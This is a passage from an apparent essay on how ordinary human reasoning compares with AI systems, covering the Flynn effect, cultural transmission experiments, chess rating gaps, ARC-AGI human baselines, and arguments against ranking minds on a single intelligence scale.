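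Many adults do what the child does. In 1977 Deanna Kuhn and colleagues found that only about 30% of the adults they tested had fully mastered formal operations, Piaget's last stage, while 15% showed no sign of them. Most were in between. Piaget had already revised his view in 1972, when he suggested that people reach this stage in different fields, depending on their talents and their work, so a mechanic might test the possible causes of a breakdown one by one but not know how to approach the pendulum problem.

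Prompting can also improve performance. Fred Danner and Mary Carol Day gave American children and teenagers hints on a few problems of this kind, then a new one without hints. The ten-year-olds improved little, but most of the older teenagers could now solve it. As with the bat and ball, many people who fail the first time need very little help to succeed. These teenagers were still at school, though, and the result may not hold for a fifty-year-old who left at fourteen.

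### Rising scores and the recent falls

IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century. Publishers reset their tests to keep the average at 100, which hides the rise, but people who take an old test usually beat the old average. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in many countries. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people and found an average gain of about three points a decade. People gained roughly twice as much on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles as on tests of knowledge.

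Some gains were much faster. Scores among young Dutchmen taking the same puzzle test for military service rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. By the standards of 1982, the median recruit of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80, putting him in the bottom tenth.

Flynn didn't believe that most of the older generation had been that dull. He thought people had learned to look at the world more abstractly, and he cited Luria's villagers in support. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas people now say that both are mammals. Other researchers give more weight to better food and health, which could have improved people's brains and not just their habits of thought. Longer schooling and practice at taking tests probably contributed too. Flynn's explanation fits the larger gains on puzzles, which schools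 don't teach directly. But the explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each one matters.

The rise has since reversed in several countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied Norwegian conscripts and reported in 2018 that scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so it can't be the result of immigration or of less intelligent parents having more children. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that scores on verbal and pattern-finding tests fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating shapes rose. Their nearly 400,000 participants had chosen to take a test online, so the kind of person taking it may have changed.

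This makes "the median human" a less stable standard than it sounds. A machine that matched the median Dutch recruit of 1952 on these puzzles would have scored below about nine in ten recruits thirty years later.

### Intelligence as something people share

If schooling and culture affect scores this much, perhaps much of what we call human intelligence lies outside individual brains. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that people are clever mainly because they share what they know within large groups and pass it on. Each generation inherits tools, recipes and ways of thinking, including counting systems and fractions, and adds a little to them. They think human brains grew large mainly for learning from others, not for solving problems alone.

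In other work, Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They lived largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills didn't prepare it that way, and both men died. They had every reason to think hard, but thinking couldn't replace what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

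Henrich and Muthukrishna also note that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, as happened with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. They cite American patent records from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in counties with a greater mix of backgrounds. The same person might therefore look more creative in one place than in another.

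Knowledge built up over generations would help to explain both moon rockets and the late start of civilisation. But to show how poor individual reasoning is, Henrich and Muthukrishna rely on research on biases, which they say makes people look like "complete morons". That research supports a milder conclusion. Somebody also has to make each improvement, and people have to understand a good deal to use what they inherit, more than a chimpanzee could even if it grew up surrounded by books.

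### The wheel that got faster

Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether technology can improve without anybody understanding it. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of twelve positions. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student in the chain.

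The wheel's speed depends on two things. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start when they are placed unevenly, so that the wheel's centre of mass begins high. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

Average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the fifth, with a maximum of about 154. Understanding didn't improve, as the first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this made no clear difference to speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and students who received a theory about only one of the two relevant factors tended to explore only that factor. For example, students who had read that weights should be near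 the centre learned more about that and less about placing them unevenly.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the quiz was flawed. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, its third answer, "no difference", was always wrong, but some students might have chosen it because they expected it to be right some of the time. The team repeated the experiment without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

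*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. People's written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Quiz scores were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the quiz was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but the quiz asked them to compare pictures of wheels.

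So the original result probably depends on how one measures understanding. Even so, people can improve a device a great deal while understanding it only partly. This seems true outside the laboratory too. Skilled Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania, for instance, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others.

### Whether copying and luck could be enough

Defenders of individual reasoning argue that blind trial and copying could never find good designs among so many possible ones. Even the wheel has $12^4 = 20{,}736$ settings, and a chain of five students tries only 25. If they chose at random, their chance of hitting one of the best 1% of settings would be

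$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%.$$

A bow has many more features than a wheel. If a bow had ten features with ten options for each, there would be ten billion possible bows, too many for any tribe to try.

But people who copy keep what works and change a little each time, rather than starting again. If each feature of the bow could be improved separately, a hundred trials would be enough to try every option for all ten features. Natural selection works in much the same way, and it produced eyes and wings without any understanding. Trial and copying stop producing improvements when two features have to change together. A more powerful bow needs stiffer arrows, so changing either one alone may make the weapon worse. A maker who understands the connection can change both at once.

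The students didn't search blindly either. Derex and colleagues note that their wheels mostly had the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where the fast settings are, and that this must have sped up the improvement. The researchers couldn't tell whether this preference came from past experience, schooling or an intuitive feel for physics. Whatever its source, it helped the students with an unfamiliar problem, which is some evidence of general ability, though a good guess about where to put a weight needn't involve deliberate reasoning.

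The disagreement also affects how we interpret the distant past. The Past's *Technological evolution* reports a 2026 finding of early arrow poison in southern Africa. Anders Högberg, who led the Gothenburg study, called it a clear sign of advanced thinking. Somebody probably had to connect the poison with the animal's death hours later, but most of the hunters who used it could have learned the recipe from their parents, as the dispatcher learned to use a phone she couldn't build.

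### From the village idiot to Einstein

People also disagree about how far the median human is from the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee some way along it, and a "village idiot" and Einstein much further on, almost side by side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both wanted to show that a machine could go from the lowest human level to the highest very quickly.

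The case for a narrow range of human ability is that all humans have much the same brain, and even a dull adult can talk, plan and use tools in ways no chimpanzee can. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the best-known IQ tests, compared people near the top and bottom on many physical and mental measures. He left out the most extreme one in a thousand at each end and found that the best of the rest were seldom more than about three times as good as the worst.

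Chess suggests the opposite. Ratings predict results by a formula in which a player rated $d$ points below her opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

of a point per game. Suppose a beginner is rated 400, a casual player 1,000 and Magnus Carlsen 2,850. The casual player would take about one point in every 32 games from someone 600 points stronger, but only about one in 42,000 from Carlsen. On this scale she is far closer to the beginner. Many other skills look similar, since most people who play the guitar or write computer code do so only a little better than a novice.

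Both sides can be right because they use different scales. A champion runs a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary runner in about four and a half. The champion is little more than twice as fast but would win every race between them. Percentile definitions of AGI give a machine's rank but not the size of the gaps between ranks. The Survey of Adult Skills does describe what people at different points can do. In literacy, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults is about 140 points, or nearly three levels. A person near the bottom can find a clearly marked fact on a page, while one near the top can weigh conflicting claims across several long documents.

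Some evidence for a wide range of human ability is circular. The median human couldn't have discovered general relativity, but people choose that example because hardly anyone could have. However narrow the range was, there would always be something only the best could do.

Differences in skill also exaggerate differences in capacity, because most people never practise most things. The median adult couldn't read a thousand years ago but can now. But David Hambrick and colleagues estimated in 2014 that practice accounts for only about a third of the variation in skill among chess players. The rest could come from starting young, having a good memory, caring more about the game or being more intelligent. No study has tested this by teaching chess to a random sample of adults for ten years.

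## People and machines on the same tasks

Practice affects almost any test of skill, so it helps to give people problems that nobody has practised. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles for this purpose, now called ARC-AGI-1, and harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Researchers have given all three versions to hundreds of people as well as to machines, so the results are some of the most direct evidence of how ordinary people handle unfamiliar problems.

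### Solving a puzzle without instructions

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which each starting grid contains a rectangular frame with holes in it and some loose coloured shapes. A solver might first notice that the answer always shows only the framed area, and then that each hole is filled with the colour of the loose shape that matches it. But the loose shapes are the wrong size. The full rule is to cut out the frame, resize each shape and put it in the hole it fits, and a solver who misses the resizing will get the puzzle wrong.

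ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games instead. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the rules of one game, BP35. Pressing left moves the player one cell in that direction, unless something solid is in the way. Gravity can pull upwards, and clicking a green support removes it. Players have to discover these rules themselves. Liu and colleagues paid 64 people to think aloud while they played. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work.

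### How people can score both 60% and 100%

Suppose five people try the same five puzzles.

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| Ben | – | solved | solved | solved | – | 60% |
| Carla | – | – | solved | solved | solved | 60% |
| Dev | solved | – | – | solved | solved | 60% |
| Eve | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |

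The average person scores 60%, and nobody scores higher. But each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so between them humans can solve 100% of the puzzles.

These two figures don't tell us how the median person did. If Ann, Ben and Carla had solved every task and the other two had solved none, the average would still be 60%, but the median would be 100%. If Ann and Ben had solved every task and the others had solved two, two and one, the average would again be 60%, but the median would be 40%.

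The real results follow the same pattern. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, on ARC-AGI-1. Most got five puzzles, with three attempts at each. On the harder half of the puzzles, a third of people solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games. Players completed every level in 145 of those plays. The machine scores in the next table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads or ties for the lead on each version of ARC-AGI.

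| Version | People who took part | Their average | Puzzles that people solved | Best machine score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, harder half | 946 online workers | 64% of puzzles | 98.8%, by at least one person | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people, in person | 66% of attempted grids | 100%, by at least two people | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 people, in person | 42% of plays of the public games | 100%, by at least two people | 100% |

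(ARC Prize's own website gives 458 people for ARC-AGI-3.)

The human and machine columns aren't strictly comparable, because ARC Prize scores machines on unpublished puzzles, and the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are harder for people than the public ones. Even so, the best machines now do much better than the average person on all three versions. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best model at the March launch scored 0.5%. By early September, GPT-6 had reached 99.95%.

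The 100% for people is less impressive than it looks, because ARC Prize kept a puzzle in the last two versions only if at least two people had solved it. About ten people tried each game in ARC-AGI-3. If only one person in five is able to solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will do so is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 62\%.$$

So a game that defeats four fifths of the population would usually have got in.

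### How the median player did

For five of the public games, ARC Prize's table shows how far every player got. Out of 50 plays, 28 reached the end, 36 got at least halfway, and 7 failed to complete the first level. In BP35, one of the hardest games, only 2 of 14 players finished, but at least 10 completed six or more of the nine levels. So most players made good progress in games they had never seen and that nobody had explained to them. This is better evidence of a general ability than anything in the card and bat-and-ball experiments.

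Players could probably have done better than this. They had about 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. ARC Prize paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by moving on to an easier game. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who constantly moved on in this way.

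The players, however, were people who could come to a test centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday, not a random sample of adults. This may matter less than expected, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between ARC-AGI-2 scores and people's occupation or experience with maths, programming or puzzles. But the test centre is unlikely to have attracted many people who never went to school.

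GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this median covers only players who completed the level. If ten people try a level and five complete it, the median player is the third best of the ten. On those 96% of levels, Astra therefore did better than a player who was already above average.

This baseline also makes people look better on the official scale than most of them are. If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and a player takes $a$, her score for that level is

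$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of 15. Suppose the dispatcher completes the first four levels, takes one and a half times as many actions as the baseline, and gets stuck on the fifth. She earns 44% on each completed level, and those levels carry 10/15 of the weight, so her total is 30%. She has understood most of the game but scores less than a third of what ARC Prize treats as the human level. A LessWrong user called momom2 complained about this and estimated from the paper's graphs that the average person would score somewhere between 40% and 80%.

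*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing other minds with an inflated idea of what humans can do. The launch comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for machines is a mild example. The machines were far behind, but 100% was not a typical person's score.

### How a human baseline can mislead

In a 2025 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that researchers often lacked baselines good enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. They recommended more rigour in choosing and testing participants, and provided a checklist of what to report.

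Whether a machine has reached human level can depend on which people it is compared with. Until researchers tested larger groups, the main human scores on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were those of two people, who got 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% using a great deal of computing power. That was well below those two people's scores but well above the online workers' average of 64%, although the three figures come from different sets of puzzles. Other benchmarks have the same problem. *VISTA (2026)* describes a visual test called BabyVision, whose human baseline comes from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Their average isn't the median adult's score, though it may still be a fair target for a machine.

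About a quarter of LeGris and colleagues' participants on the harder puzzles left before finishing all five. If they had failed every remaining puzzle, the average would have been 56% instead of 64%, and if they had solved them all, it would have been 69%.

The number of attempts matters even more. People solved 48% of the harder puzzles on the first attempt, 60% within two and 64% within three. A researcher who allowed a machine three attempts and people only one would make the machine look better than it was. Time limits could have a similar effect, but researchers seldom report them. *HumanVQA (2026)* examined reports on 101 tests of how well models understand images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

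Prior practice on similar tasks is hard to rule out for either people or models. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 some puzzles with numbers in place of colours, without saying where they came from. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers with the right colours, which suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. People bring experience too, as the player who thought of Mario did. But only people get tired, while an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

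A reader can allow for most of these problems if researchers describe what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models, covers the number of people, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. To learn about the median human, a reader would also need to know how the sample differed from the population and how the scores were spread around the average.

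### Competence and performance

Even a fair score shows only how someone performed on that occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). This distinction is close to the one between capacity and use, but performance also includes failures unrelated to motivation.

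Psychologists who study babies have long had to distinguish between lacking an ability and failing to show it. A baby who drops a toy might seem not to know that things fall. But if she watches a puppet show, she stares longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. She apparently expects unsupported things to fall and lacks only the control to keep hold of her toy. Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract had been stopping him from learning to talk. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

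Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limitations, such as blurred vision.
- Give people the machine's limitations.
- Give each a version of the task that suits it.

Some image-recognition programs labelled a meaningless pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle. They had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain the odd answer. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same kind of choice, the participants picked the programs' label more often than chance would predict.

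Some failures persist under fairer conditions. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. He concludes that this was probably a real difference from people rather than an accident of the test.

### Which errors to excuse

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily make these allowances for people but rarely for language models. In one study, people followed the grammar of sentences with clauses nested inside each other better than models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

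A reasonable rule for both people and machines is to excuse an error if it disappears once we remove an obstacle without supplying any of the answer. Someone who overlooks a unicorn's four horns while skimming has an excuse if she notices them on a careful reading. Sarah Constantin's acquaintances have a weaker excuse, because they looked for flaws and still found none. Lack of effort doesn't explain most of the Nairobi students' failures on the abstract card task either, since offering them a month's income made no difference.

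The same rule excuses some machine errors. A model that gets a problem wrong when it must answer at once, but right when it can reason first, is like a student who needs pen and paper for a sum. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The second harness gave it no extra information about the games. A person who forgot all her thoughts after each move, apart from a few notes, would also do worse, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't reason.

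Other cases are less clear. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games while looking at three of them. On a version of a fourth game, it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. The model evidently had some of the necessary ability, but part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the harness, just as part of the credit for a pupil's answer belongs to a teacher who walks the pupil through every step. On BP35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness, so we have no reason to excuse that failure.

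A fair comparison must also make allowances for the people. Those who played ARC-AGI-3 had no notepad, while Astra kept detailed notes. The score also counts moves but not the amount of thinking between them. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game in computing, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Even if Astra learns the games from fewer moves than most people, we can doubt whether it learns them more cheaply.

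Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a machine's solution because a person wouldn't have found it that way. In Liu and colleagues' study, half of the successful human runs included a vague description of how something worked, for example that an enemy was following the player's path. Only 14% of successful model runs did, and one model recorded an enemy's exact route as a list of coordinates. If precise notes help a model finish a new game, they aren't evidence that it lacks intelligence, even though they may seem less human.

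Excusing someone's errors helps us judge what she can do, but it doesn't make her reliable. If the dispatcher forgot the school lunches because she was daydreaming, the children would still be hungry. An employer choosing between a person and a machine should count all the errors each would make under working conditions, including the excusable ones.

### A theorem and a freelance job

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, and the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it since then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

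In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. The index uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 did far better, but it still fell short of an ordinary working professional on nearly three projects in five.

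Claude's percentile among humans is hard to estimate from these results. In mathematics, it has helped achieve results that no human had achieved before. On the freelance projects, it usually does worse than the person who got the job, though the median adult, who has never trained as a designer or animator, would probably do worse still.

To see why a combined percentile doesn't help, suppose a machine is at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 30th in dealing with customers, while the dispatcher is at the 50th and the 60th. If mathematics has a weight of $w$ and customers have the rest, the machine ranks higher when

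$$99w + 30(1-w) > 50w + 60(1-w),$$

which is true when $w$ is above about 0.38. Someone who gives mathematics half the weight will rank the machine first, and someone who gives it a quarter will rank the dispatcher first. Neither of them has made a mistake.

We could do the same with two people, but it would matter less because human abilities are correlated, so a person's rank on one test is some guide to their rank on others. We can't assume that a machine's abilities are correlated in the same way.

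### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent beings. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments that a system can handle. Turning this into one number would require dividing the goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do that. A system that scored 3.56 by one method would get a very different score by another, equally plausible method.

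Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they point out that humans have blind spots, so they doubt that humans should set the standard. We can't sense electric fields in water, for example, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make. If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to tell whether a system is generally intelligent. IQ tests can be informative about people because people who do well on the puzzles tend to do well at other things.

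This is a strong argument against saying exactly how far a machine is above or below the median human, but a weaker one against rough comparisons. A pocket calculator multiplies better than the dispatcher, but it would rank above her overall only if multiplication counted for almost all of intelligence. When every sensible choice of weights gives the same order, it matters little that the exact weights are arbitrary. The comparison is harder for pairs like the dispatcher and Claude, where sensible people could choose weights that give opposite orders.

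### Scoring each ability separately

One alternative is to leave the abilities separate, as Burnell and colleagues propose for their ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, researchers would test a machine on many tasks, using questions it couldn't have seen in training, then show where it falls in the human range.

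The result is a profile, so nobody has to decide how much memory matters compared with social cognition. It would also be more useful to an employer, who could look only at social cognition when hiring for a complaints desk.

A profile still involves some arbitrary choices, because somebody has to pick the faculties and the tasks. A single faculty can also hide as much variation as a single scale does. Proving a theorem and noticing that a customer might not mind waiting for a sofa both involve reasoning, but a machine could be much better at one than the other. Once a machine passes the best human, percentiles can't show how far ahead it is. Each faculty also needs its own human baseline, with all the problems of recruitment, pay and time limits.

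A single number is still useful for tracking one kind of system over time. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. The weights behind those totals are open to dispute, but the improvement is large. A single number also works well when the task is fixed. A client deciding whether to give a freelance project to Fable 5.2 needs to know its success rate on similar projects, its price and the cost of a failure, not whether it is more intelligent than the dispatcher.
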